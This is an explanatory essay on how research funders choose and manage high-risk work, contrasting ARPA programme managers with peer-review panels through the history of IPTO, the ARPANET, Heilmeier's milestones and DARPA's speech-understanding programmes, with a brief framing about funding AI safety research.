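# Programme managers or reviewed grants: how to fund high-risk, long-horizon research, and what suits AI safety

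## How programme managers and reviewed grants work

Two approaches dominate discussion of how agencies and foundations should choose and supervise the scientific research they fund. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hires technical experts as programme managers for a few years and lets each one set a research goal, choose who works on it and stop what fails. Most public science funders instead invite proposals, ask a panel of outside specialists to score them, and fund those near the top. Far more money is awarded through these panels. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* reports that peer review was used to allocate more than 80% of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and more than 90% of research funding at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), based on figures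 from about 2017 to 2019.

Funders now use both approaches to support research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through faults in the systems or through how people use them. A large part of the field is alignment research, which works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system that does well in training may still behave differently in use. Some safety work has a clear end point. Formal verification, for instance, means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, so researchers can tell when they have succeeded. Other work is closer to basic science. A theorist who asks how to predict a trained network's behaviour in untested situations may need years to learn whether the question was well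 put.

### Origins

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957, the US Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 to prevent further technological surprises. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) traces the agency's history from there. ARPA first worked on the space programme, then turned to risky military technology that private firms would not support once NASA was operating. During the 1960s its staff worked under few layers of management and could carry unspent money into the next year. The agency became DARPA in 1972, when it added "Defense" to its name. Other parts of the US government later copied it, including the Department of Energy, whose version, ARPA-E, received its first money in 2009. By 2018 DARPA had roughly 100 programme managers and a budget of about $3 billion a year.

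*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) repeats an account that proposal review in the United States began informally at the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s. When a proposal was at the edge of a grants manager's expertise, he would mail a copy to a colleague and follow up by telephone, but he still made the decision himself.

That origin story is probably too neat. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, notes that the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, was formalising the refereeing of grants in the 1920s and 1930s, partly to be fair to researchers without a national reputation. But she finds that outside review was rare at funders before the Second World War. The Rockefeller Foundation, a major patron of science at the time, generally let its own employees decide. Outside review spread as federal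 funding grew. *The origins of NIH medical research grants* (Tabor, 2022) describes how NIH took over the government's wartime medical research contracts at the end of 1945 and turned them into grants. NIH soon set up standing panels to judge new applications, and by 1950 those panels were giving numerical scores so that it could fund applications in order of merit.

Even then officials had the last word. Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017) dates the change at the NSF to 1975, when members of Congress attacked the foundation for frivolous grants. One complained that its staff had too much power over decisions and gave referees too little weight. The NSF promised an audit office to check that its directors took referees' reports seriously. At the NSF, at least, firm deference to reviewers therefore began after ARPA was founded.

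### One idea, two routes

A chemist with an idea for a battery cheap enough to store power for the electricity grid can get money from ARPA-E only if someone at the agency is already interested in grid storage.

A programme manager is a technical expert on a fixed term who designs a research programme, chooses its projects and steers them. (ARPA-E uses the title "program director".) Programme managers come from universities, companies and government laboratories, and typically stay three to five years. At ARPA-E, a new one may spend up to 18 months consulting researchers and firms, holding workshops and looking for a gap that a modest sum could fill. The manager then pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more work. A typical programme might divide $30 million among ten teams. In 2010, ARPA-E started a grid-storage programme that would consider only ideas with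 a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below what storage cost at the time.

The chemist answers the agency's public call with a short concept paper. If the agency encourages her, she writes a full proposal with a budget and a list of milestones, meaning results due by agreed dates. Outside experts score it, and she may reply to their comments. The programme manager then reads everything and recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency makes the final decision, and staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the head follows the recommendation in the vast majority of cases. DARPA's managers can skip the outside reviewers. They also put teams together, introducing people who would not otherwise have met. Flexible contracting rules let them commit millions of dollars almost overnight.

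Once funded, the chemist becomes a "performer", the agencies' term for a team or organisation paid to do research in a programme. She reports every quarter. The programme manager can revise her tasks, milestones, budget and end date while the project runs, which is called active management. At ARPA-E such changes more often enlarged a project than cut it, though missing a major milestone made termination far more likely. Azoulay and colleagues define the ARPA model as the combination of a flexible agency and programme managers who design programmes, select projects at their own discretion and manage them actively. Discretion here means that one official can fund a proposal whatever its review scores.

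Now suppose she goes to a conventional funder instead. She can apply for an investigator-initiated grant, which funds a question the researcher chose, even if nobody at the funder has thought about grid storage. A peer-review panel of outside experts judges her proposal against the others, either at a meeting or in separate written reviews. The funder ranks the proposals and funds them in order until the budget runs out. At NIH, an advisory council also reviews the panel's work before the director of the relevant institute decides.

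After the award, the funder mostly leaves the researcher alone. Tabor describes an extreme version in NIH's early years, when researchers could freely change both the research plan and the planned spending as long as they spent the money on research and followed their university's rules. They had to reapply every year, on the understanding that reviewers would favour anyone making progress. This freedom was deliberate. The wartime programme had used contracts because they gave the government more control. Other reviewed grants are stricter and set milestones on which the next payment may depend.

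As of 2026, "pays down the list" only partly describes NIH. About half its institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff based on review scores, and normally funded the applications within it. NIH (2025) ended reliance on paylines from January 2026 and told institutes to weigh the full reviews alongside their priorities and budgets. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) proposes reporting three categories: "Most Competitive" for the top quarter of applications, "Competitive" for the next quarter and "Not Discussed" for the rest. The consultation closes on 13 October 2026. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) argues that dropping the final score would free programme officials to use their own judgment.

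That gives NIH staff somewhat more discretion, but it does not make NIH an ARPA, because its officials still choose among questions that mostly come from researchers and gain no new control over the work once it starts. Discretion can also go to officials who lack technical expertise. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reports that an executive order of August 2025 told senior officials not to "routinely defer" to peer reviewers and gave political appointees the power to cancel grants. The case for programme managers rests on their technical knowledge, so it does not support that order.

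### Four separate choices

The usual contrast between programme managers and peer review combines four choices that a funder can make separately: who sets the question, who selects the projects, who controls the work, and how long the funding lasts.

The way a funder selects proposals need not depend on who chose the research question. NIH's standard project grant, the R01, can support a researcher's own idea or a response to an institute's call for work on a specific problem, and a panel scores the proposal in both cases.

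The argument for letting programme managers select projects at their own discretion is that ranking by average score favours proposals nobody much dislikes, while novel ideas tend to divide people. If three reviewers mark proposals from one to five, a proposal with marks of 4, 4 and 4 beats one with 5, 5 and 1, although two of the three gave the loser top marks. A programme manager can back the divisive proposal. But the reviewer who gave it a 1 may have been right, and a manager deciding alone has fewer people to catch a mistake. Azoulay and colleagues concede that discretion makes an agency depend heavily on the talent of the people it hires. They add that a manager on a short term may leave before anyone can judge the results, and that the manager's next job does not necessarily depend on those results.

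A funder can use both programme managers and milestones, because the first are a way of selecting research and the second a way of controlling it. The popular picture is most wrong on this point, as people sometimes contrast free-wheeling programme managers with grants tied to milestones. DARPA has had programme managers throughout its history, but its use of milestones has varied. In the 1960s and again in the 1990s, it issued broad calls and bet on people. Under two directors, George Heilmeier (1975–77) and Tony Tether (2001–08), it relied heavily on go/no-go reviews, which are scheduled decisions to continue or end a project according to whether it has met its milestones. Fuchs's lecture slides, *ARPA*, sum up the Heilmeier years with the phrase "mid-term exams". Many peer-reviewed grants, meanwhile, have no binding milestones.

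Projects run for similar lengths of time under the two systems, typically three years at ARPA-E and three to five for R01 grants. But a manager's term at an ARPA agency often ends before the projects do. A manager who spends the first 18 months of a three-year term designing a programme has only 18 months left when the projects are just starting. Unless the agency renews the appointment, a successor will probably be running them at the end.

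Azoulay and colleagues suspect that each element of this package raises the value of the others, which is a serious objection to separating them. A manager who picks long shots needs the power to end the ones that fail, and an expert good enough to be trusted with selection may not take the job without authority over the rest of the process. If they are right, a funder that adopts manager discretion without active management could do worse than one that adopts none of the package. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and say that research has yet to explore how these choices interact.

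### A grid for placing funders

Azoulay and colleagues classify funders by two questions: whether ideas start with researchers or with a mission the funder has set, and whether researchers or the funder's staff control the work. In their scheme, researchers both originate the ideas and control the work at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder that backs "people, not projects", and in some NIH and NSF programmes. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative choose the mission and then leave researchers free. Venture capitalists wait for founders to bring ideas and then involve themselves closely. ARPA agencies set the mission and manage the work.

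The same two questions give a rough place to other funders, including several that pay for AI safety.

| | Researchers bring the question | The funder sets the mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers control the work** | Howard Hughes Medical Institute; most NIH project grants | ARPA's computing office in the 1960s; the Alignment Project; philanthropic calls for AI safety proposals |
| **The funder controls the work** | The Human Brain Project | DARPA in its milestone periods and in its programmes on reliable AI; ARPA-E; ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme |

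ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British agency modelled on ARPA. The Alignment Project is a grant fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort to study and simulate the brain, fits awkwardly beside venture capital. Scientists proposed it, and the European Commission then held it to deliverables that outside reviewers checked, but no single expert steered it. ARPA's early computing grants and DARPA's later programmes fall into different categories, although the same agency ran them all.

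The grid has no axis for duration or for who selects the projects. A funder that set a mission, let a panel pick the projects and then managed them tightly would fall in the same box as DARPA.

### Why results are slow to settle the argument

Advocates of the ARPA model usually have high-risk research in mind, which is likely to miss its aims but very valuable if it succeeds. A few such projects yield most of the value, so one success can make up for many failures. DARPA's admirers judge it by successes such as the internet and GPS rather than by its median project.

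Skewed returns make funders very hard to compare. Suppose an ordinary funder gets one breakthrough per thousand projects on average, and a funder twice as good gets two. After 100 projects, the ordinary funder has about a 10% chance of having backed a breakthrough, and the better one about 18%. Most likely, neither has backed one. After 1,000 projects, the better funder would still have a 14% chance of having found nothing, while the ordinary one would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At $3 million a project, funding 1,000 projects would cost each funder $3 billion, and the comparison could still be inconclusive.

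Evaluation is harder still because much of this research is long-horizon, meaning that nobody can judge its value until years after the work is done. A new storage device may succeed completely in a three-year project and still take decades to change the energy market. Evaluators therefore rely on what they can count early, such as patents and papers, which are useful for judging ordinary projects but much less so for the rare one that matters.

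An ARPA agency's success also cannot show by itself whether choosing the team or steering it was responsible, because the same person usually did both.

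## ARPA's computing office, 1962 to 1974

The internet grew out of the work of a small ARPA office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which opened in 1962. Its directors chose projects on their own judgement and then mostly left the researchers to run them. IPTO's record is therefore good evidence about letting managers choose projects at their own discretion, but much weaker evidence about active management.

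IPTO's official purpose was military. President Kennedy had asked in 1961 for more flexible command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had argued in a 1960 paper that people and computers should solve problems together, each doing what it did best. Licklider built the office's agenda around time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). Ruina was busy with missile defence, which had far more money, and left the work to him.

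The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, gives IPTO's budget as $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office from 1968 to 1973, remembered faster growth, telling Norberg (1989) in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* that it was spending about $50 million a year when he left. The congressional records Norberg had with him showed about $28 million for 1971, but Roberts thought they left out a category of money. Even on the lower figures, IPTO spent far more on computing than the Office of Naval Research.

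### How the office worked

An IPTO programme manager with an idea had to convince two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Nobody outside ARPA scored proposals. Licklider had a colonel to meet the many visitors who came to sell him something. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he estimated that about one in 30 or 40 had anything worth funding.

Roberts deliberately kept the staff tiny. He had looked at military research offices where an officer might hand out $200,000 in amounts of $10,000. He reasoned that this paid for about three researchers, so the job attracted people suited to managing three researchers. At IPTO one person handled $10 million or more, and Roberts believed this let him hire much better managers.

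IPTO gave large sums, often for several years at a time, to groups at a few universities such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Unlike the NSF, it did not have to consider spreading its grants around the country. Robert Taylor, who ran the office before Roberts, could not remember ever funding a lone researcher. He thought such people could find money elsewhere. Long contracts let doctoral students count on support until they finished. Every year IPTO brought the heads of its research groups together to present their work and argue about it.

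At the time, the Defense Department closely monitored most of its contracts against a specification. IPTO monitored its researchers much less, and was closer to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's funding of people than to DARPA in the periods when it managed by milestones. Researchers still had to write progress reports, but Licklider said he could always point out that the Office of Naval Research and its Air Force counterpart were making sure this got done. He also recalled practically writing some proposals himself, because he could not get a researcher to understand that a proposal had to have milestones. Licklider evidently thought of the milestones as a formality.

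Roberts intervened more. He told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, because he did not want to pay for 10% improvements. He also stopped funding new operating systems. He wanted work two or three years ahead of anything industry would pay for. His decisions upset the researchers, but he was ending lines of research he thought had run their course, rather than checking whether projects had met their deadlines.

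The directors also found their own successors. In 1964 Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, a young graphics researcher he had met at MIT. Sutherland was a second lieutenant, and ARPA had to make special arrangements because a colonel could not report to him. Taylor came from NASA and took over in 1966. He tried to recruit Roberts from Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT defence laboratory, but Roberts was enjoying his research and turned him down several times. Charles Herzfeld, by then ARPA's director, called the head of the laboratory, which got about 51% of its funding from ARPA. The head told Roberts that the move would be good for his career. Roberts arrived at the end of 1966 on the understanding that he would take over the office.

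### Project MAC

A time-sharing computer switches among its users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Sharing one large mainframe was cheaper than buying several small ones, because a mainframe's power rose roughly with the square of its price. A machine that cost twice as much could do the work of about four smaller ones.

Licklider wanted a big demonstration at MIT, which had groups in artificial intelligence, computer-aided design and programming languages, as well as a time-sharing system that had been running since 1961. IPTO did not start that system. The National Research Council credits an NSF grant for the design, while Licklider remembered the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor. Licklider openly said he funded other people's existing work because he needed something he could finish and show. He had come to Washington for one year and stayed for two, and anything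 significant took longer than that.

Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, wrote the proposal after two or three long talks with Licklider. Licklider's conditions were interactive computing, assurance that good people would do the work, and a summer study that would draw in researchers from across the industry. He also expected MIT's staff to help him with the wider programme, but he did not want that in writing. He insisted on certain subjects, including artificial intelligence and graphics, but otherwise MIT had a lot of freedom to choose the projects.

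Work on Project MAC began in spring 1963. According to MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964), the Office of Naval Research awarded the first contract, for $2.22 million, on ARPA's behalf. Total funding reached $25 million by 1970.

Ruina and his superiors in the office of the Secretary of Defense could have refused, but a computer scientist who thought the money was misspent had no vote. One official in the Secretary's office disliked how Licklider was spending the money and asked a younger colleague to write a letter saying the work had no real value. The colleague went to see Licklider instead, and they agreed to forget about it.

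By 1964 the existing system served 24 terminals around the campus. From 1965 the project worked with General Electric and Bell Laboratories on a much more ambitious successor, Multics. The work was difficult, and Bell Laboratories pulled out in 1969 when it realised that a commercial product was still many years away. Two of its researchers, frustrated by how complicated Multics had become, then wrote Unix, a simpler operating system that spread through universities and later through industry. MIT did get Multics working, and it eventually supported 1,000 terminals, although a go/no-go review in 1968 would have had fair grounds for ending the project.

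Commercial time-sharing developed faster than Multics did. By 1967 about 20 firms were competing to sell it as a service, a business worth $20 million, and by the mid-1970s almost every mainframe on sale supported it.

Licklider had also paid far in advance, so when Roberts arrived, Project MAC had money for the next three years. Congress did not much like that, but Roberts found it very useful because he could give the project nothing for two years without interrupting it, and spend the money it would have received on something new.

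### The ARPANET

Taylor had three terminals, each connected to a different ARPA-funded computer. He could not get from one system to another, and according to the Computer History Museum, this gave him the idea of a network. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers* retells the popular story that he took the idea to Herzfeld in 1966 and came away with a million dollars.

The participants' own accounts are less tidy. In the interview published by Pelkey (2017), Taylor could not remember the first sum but thought it was probably about a million dollars. He also got a post for a programme manager, and he had already been questioning Roberts about using telephone lines to link computers. In the interview *Charles Herzfeld*, Herzfeld complained that Taylor's version made it sound as if he had never heard of the idea before. Roberts traced his own interest to a 1962 conference where Licklider talked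 about a "galactic network". Herzfeld's quick approval therefore followed about four years of conversation among people who knew one another well. Herzfeld said he found the money the way a director always could, by killing something less exciting to pay for something exciting.

Roberts presented his plan in 1967 to the heads of the groups that IPTO funded. They did not want to share their computers, and he was sure they would have voted against it. IPTO told them they would take part anyway, and that it would not buy them new machines until they had used up what the network could offer.

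Communications engineers objected to the plan on technical grounds. It depended on packet switching, which breaks a message into small addressed pieces that travel independently through the network. According to Taylor, engineers at Bell Laboratories said flatly that this would not work. People from the Defense Communications Agency booed Roberts when he gave talks.

Roberts constantly consulted his peers about how to build the network, and their advice improved the design, but he did not let them decide whether to build it. Wesley Clark, who led one of the funded groups, suggested putting the network software on a small separate computer at each site. A British team under Donald Davies stayed up all night arguing with Roberts at a conference and persuaded him to consider lines about five times faster than he had planned.

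IPTO invited bids to build a four-site network. The National Research Council reports more than 100 responses, though IBM and Control Data chose not to bid. In December 1968 the contract went to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The National Research Council says Roberts chose the firm. Azoulay and colleagues repeat an account in which Taylor preferred BBN's team to the defence contractor Raytheon because it was a better "cultural fit", a quality that a review panel would have had trouble scoring.

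BBN was also Licklider's old employer. While he ran IPTO he refused to fund the firm, and when one of its founders came to complain, Licklider told him to deal with the director's office. Such conflicts of interest matter more when one programme manager decides alone, because no other reviewers' votes can dilute a biased judgement.

IPTO also controlled the two projects differently, and was strict about the work when it knew what it wanted built. Roberts designed the network himself and wrote the request that contractors answered, whereas MIT decided much of its own programme.

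BBN's equipment was running at the first site, the University of California at Los Angeles, by September 1969. By 1975 the network had nearly 100 sites. Taylor had wanted researchers to use one another's computers over the network, but they made only a few experiments in doing so. They used it for email instead, after a BBN engineer wrote the first network email program in 1972. The following year Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf worked out a way to join separate networks, and the internet still runs on a version of it. An evaluator who in 1972 judged the ARPANET by its original purpose could fairly have called it a disappointment.

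### What the record can show

The National Research Council concludes that ARPA and IPTO did more for the science and technology of computing in the 1960s than any other government agency. Besides funding time-sharing and networks, ARPA helped pay for Douglas Engelbart's work in California, which produced the mouse and the first on-screen windows. It also trained a generation of researchers. Most could not expect to make a career in the few groups IPTO funded, so they took its methods elsewhere.

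It is harder to say how much of this the ARPA model deserves credit for. DARPA celebrated its successes in a 50th-anniversary report in 2008, but readers cannot work out a success rate from a list that omits the failures. IPTO's best-known troubled project was ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that ran late. Roberts admitted that trying to build the fastest machine with the newest circuits had been a mistake. He also closed projects at the RAND Corporation and cut back others. When Norberg asked him to name a programme he had ended, he said he knew there had been some but could not give the history of them all. Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academics whom DARPA has ever let into its internal archives.

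ILLIAC IV also complicates the lesson people draw from the ARPANET. Roberts thought the heads of the research groups would probably have ended the supercomputer project at some point. He kept it going partly because Congress liked it, and he estimated that it brought in more money than it cost. So the group heads were wrong about the network but quite possibly right about ILLIAC IV. They also had a stake in both decisions, since they wanted to keep their computers to themselves and wanted ILLIAC IV's money. Most of them agreed that a network would be a good thing some day, and their reluctance is weak evidence of how a disinterested panel would have judged it.

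The National Research Council thinks peer review was unlikely to back large teams, which is plausible but was never tested. The NSF put most of its computing money in those years into equipment, and had committed $66 million to university computing centres by 1970. Its research grants mainly supported individuals. If the NSF paid for MIT's first time-sharing system, IPTO's first great success began with a grant from an agency that used peer review.

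IPTO was also lucky in its timing. By 1962 the industry had reliable hardware, and the Air Force was finishing SAGE, an air-defence system, at a cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. Work on SAGE and the computer behind it had already pioneered modems and time-shared operating systems. The field was small enough for a programme manager to know all of it. An agency with the same rules should expect weaker results in a crowded, mature field.

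When asked what he had accomplished, Licklider said he could point to nothing as his own, and he credited the series of good people who ran the office and the community around it. Roberts would answer that an agency gets good people by offering large budgets and a free hand, so the people are part of the model. But both had seen how hard it was to recruit them. Most of Licklider's colleagues preferred spending government money in the laboratory to spending a few years in Washington, and Roberts came only after Herzfeld pressured his employer.

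The office could get money more easily than most of its imitators would. Its growing budget let a manager back a new idea without ending as many old ones, and Roberts also had Licklider's reserve. The Defense Department was a patient customer. Roberts said that he and ARPA's directors saw themselves as serving the whole country, and that even Congress understood this as long as the military benefited. Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA's clear mission matters more to its success than having the military as its single customer, which is another explanation they discuss. They note that the military is now only a small part of the market for computers.

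Defenders of the model can reply that luck does not explain a run of successes. Licklider backed time-sharing, Sutherland backed graphics and Taylor backed the network. Roberts got the network built, and Kahn, whom he hired in 1972, helped to turn it into the internet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it all came down to Licklider, but a weaker answer to the other objections, because the successes were not independent. All the directors drew on the same groups and the same military budget. Three of the four had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, and the fourth, Taylor, said that he had subscribed heartily to Licklider's vision. IPTO in the 1960s looks more like one long programme with four managers than like four trials of a method. Short terms may have done so little damage there because each new director already believed in the work he inherited.

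### The Mansfield Amendment

By the end of the 1960s the Vietnam War was straining the Pentagon's research budget, and students were protesting against defence research on campus. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule, named after its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, did not last long.

Some programme managers thought they could satisfy the requirement for military usefulness by rewriting their project descriptions, and often they could. Roberts presented his work on speech and artificial intelligence so that it sounded more useful to the military. When Norberg asked whether the projects really were more useful, Roberts said they were more useful than before he restated them.

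IPTO's funding also shifted from basic research, which the Pentagon calls 6.1, towards exploratory development, or 6.2. All of its computing research had started as 6.1, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was 6.2, which also supplied most of the growth after 1971. Roberts said he had protected basic research and only added applied projects, because those were easier to fund. The National Research Council sees a larger loss to basic research at IPTO, with much of that work moving to the NSF, where it was funded through peer review instead of by programme managers.

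IPTO's managers still chose projects at their own discretion, but they lost freedom over the kind of question they could fund and how long they could wait for an answer. The amendment was probably not the only cause. The National Research Council also points out that the office had matured and had a decade of ideas ready for large-scale trials. In 1972, the ARPANET and ILLIAC IV, both handled by industrial contractors, were already taking a significant share of the budget.

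Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974 and found that it had already changed, even before George Heilmeier became DARPA's director and tightened its management. Licklider now sent researchers detailed comments on their plans. In a February 1975 letter, the Stanford AI Lab (1975) told him that its group leaders finally had a reasonably clear picture of the criteria they had to meet to get ARPA's support.

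## DARPA under milestones: speech understanding and Strategic Computing

Licklider's comments on research plans were mild compared with the demands of George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975. Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had done pioneering work on liquid crystal displays at the electronics firm RCA, kept the agency's programme managers but wanted their projects to have deliverables and dates. Several later directors did the same, so the years from 1975 are the most informative part of DARPA's history on how an agency controls research after choosing it. The comparison with the 1960s is imperfect, because by 1975 money was also tighter and Congress less patient.

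### Heilmeier's questions

DARPA's director had to sign an order before the agency could fund a project. George Heilmeier said in a DARPA interview about his time there (*Dr. George Heilmeier*, 2007) that some of his predecessors as director had got out of the habit of reading these orders. He read every one and sent back comments. Roland and Shiman report in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that he checked each for concrete deliverables and milestones.

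He also settled on a standard list of questions for anyone proposing work, now called the Heilmeier Catechism. DARPA still uses it for every proposed research programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists the eight questions in the current version, paraphrased here with the weakness each can reveal.

| Question | What a poor answer suggests |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | The proposer has no definite goal, or nobody outside the field could recognise success |
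| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | The proposer does not know the existing work, or the existing work is good enough |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | There is an ambition but no idea behind it |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Nobody would use the result (Heilmeier asked specifically about national security) |
| What are the risks? | The proposer has not thought about how the work could fail (Heilmeier also wanted a plan for reducing the risks) |
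| How much will it cost? | The gain would not justify the price |
| How long will it take? | The work would outlast the money or the sponsor's patience |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | The agency would have no agreed grounds for stopping |

A peer reviewer might ask most of these questions about any grant, but the exams require the researcher to say in advance what evidence would count against the project. That is easy enough for someone building a faster chip, but a researcher who is still trying to find out whether a question makes sense may have no honest answer.

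The AI researchers, used to IPTO's loose grants, took this badly. A delegation told Heilmeier that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He thought this irresponsible. He said the researchers expected funding without proposals and wrote no reports from which he could judge their progress. When someone told him that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied it.

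By Heilmeier's account, the two sides then agreed that the researchers would work on some near-term military problems and DARPA would continue to pay for basic research. One group tried to identify Morse code operators by their touch on the key. Another tried to automate the detection of submarines in underwater sound recordings, which a few experienced Navy people could do by looking at wiggly lines on paper. Heilmeier thought both projects had been reasonably successful.

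Judging by the budget, basic research lost out under this bargain. Roland and Shiman put its share of IPTO's spending at about 60% at the start of the 1970s and 42% in the 1980 budget, though figures from Roberts's time imply that the shift came earlier. Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat, so extra applied work had to displace other work. Robert Kahn's networking research had obvious military uses and did well under Heilmeier. Licklider left, and Heilmeier found it almost impossible to replace him.

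Even so, Roland and Shiman write that by all accounts Heilmeier's measures forced some good reforms on AI research. The number of projects he stopped is unknown. When the interviewer asked how many had survived his questions, he said he did not really remember, and that it would be better to ask how many had changed.

### Speech Understanding Research

Heilmeier inherited one programme that already had a budget, a deadline and a final test. In 1971 Roberts had started a five-year effort to make computers understand connected speech, in which people talk without pausing between words. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it. Roberts wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council, his advisory board, which included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words spoken in a quiet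 room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year and planned to follow the first five years with five more. As with the ARPANET, he listened to his peers about how to do the work but decided for himself whether to do it.

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the five-year targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar suited to one task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. At that rate, a machine running 100 million instructions a second would take about six seconds to process a two-second request.

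Hardly anyone had experience of building speech understanding systems. Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University was one of several that DARPA funded, counted 10 to 15 major design decisions, each with between three and ten reasonable options. That made between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices affected one another, so his group could not test them one at a time. It built a series of complete systems that it expected to throw away, rather than working towards a single carefully planned one.

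The first, Hearsay-I, ran in June 1972 and got 69% of sentences wrong on average over a range of tasks. Dragon followed in April 1974. It represented possible utterances as a network of sounds and words, assigned probabilities to the steps between them, and searched every path for the best match to the recording. It got 51% of sentences wrong and ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. Reviewers holding a strict mid-term exam that spring would have seen both the high error rate and the loss of speed.

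Harpy, first shown in September 1976, kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities for moving from one step to the next. At each decision point, it kept only the best path so far and a few that scored nearly as well, whereas Dragon had searched every path. On a document-retrieval task with a 1,011-word vocabulary, it misunderstood 5% of requests and ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

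DARPA nevertheless ended the programme and never funded the second five years. Roland and Shiman say that Heilmeier cut speech research drastically when it failed to reach its benchmarks, which contradicts Reddy. The National Research Council's account helps to explain how both claims could have been made in good faith. Nobody had decided at the start exactly how to test the systems, and people at DARPA and among the researchers later disagreed about how the tests had been run. A system built jointly by two of the other contractors was never tested. Some of DARPA's research managers concluded that the programme had failed.

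Reddy's own results show how much the wording of the targets had left open. "A 1,000-word vocabulary" could mean an easy test or a very hard one, depending on the grammar. Hearsay-II, which his group also built, used the same 1,011 words and got about 16% of sentences wrong with a simple grammar and about 42% with a more complex one. "Many speakers" was vague too. Harpy relied on sound templates tuned to each speaker. On a separate test with spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used general templates for 20 people, and telephone noise could raise it to 11%.

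Harpy probably did meet the targets as written. But Roberts had wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, and Reddy conceded that Harpy's design used a lot of memory and would not easily handle a vocabulary that size, though he thought his group could work around this. A manager who wanted something the military could use had good reason for doubt, but the sensible response might have been a harder second test.

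James Baker, who had built Dragon, and his wife Janet took its statistical approach to IBM and later started a company, Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released a program for ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, which the National Research Council traces directly to the work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. Any examiner using the numbers available in 1976 would have ranked Dragon well below Harpy. The programme had produced both systems because its targets specified the result and left the method to the researchers.

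### Scoring on shared test data

DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. Because of the earlier quarrel, its managers and the research teams agreed in advance how to evaluate the work. Every year DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, set carefully designed tasks and supplied the test material. Teams could then compare their results directly instead of each reporting success on a task it had chosen.

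The tests soon attracted groups from outside the programme, including AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory. When one team's technique worked, the others could see this from the scores and copy it. The National Research Council says that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful methods, which then moved quickly into products. Some researchers praised DARPA for giving both the field and the commercial market a common yardstick.

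This is a gentler form of control than a go/no-go review, and it seems better for uncertain research. Nobody has to guess in the first year what will be possible in the fifth. A team that comes last learns how far behind it is and who is ahead, and the agency does not have to end the team's funding over one bad result.

The National Research Council also thinks that annual scoring may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. This is plausible, because a team with a promising but immature idea gets an embarrassing score every year until the idea works, as Dragon would have for some time. Critics saw the tests as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research than it once had. The most effective speech products came from statistics rather than mainstream AI, which nobody could have predicted when the work began.

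Scoring also does not explain all the progress that followed, because faster hardware would have helped with or without the annual tests. When the Bakers were at IBM in the late 1970s, their program needed roughly an hour to decode one sentence. Late in 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation, and they expanded their company to build it.

### Strategic Computing

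The speech work of 1984 was part of the Strategic Computing programme, through which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, hoping to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. It is the best-documented case of DARPA planning in detail, because Roland and Shiman are the two academics who got access to the agency's archives.

DARPA commissioned the historians' book on Strategic Computing and then backed out. A new office director, Howard Frank, reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. The historians never got all the files they had been promised, but they found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. The book is more trustworthy than the agency's anniversary reports because DARPA neither approved it nor paid for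 its completion.

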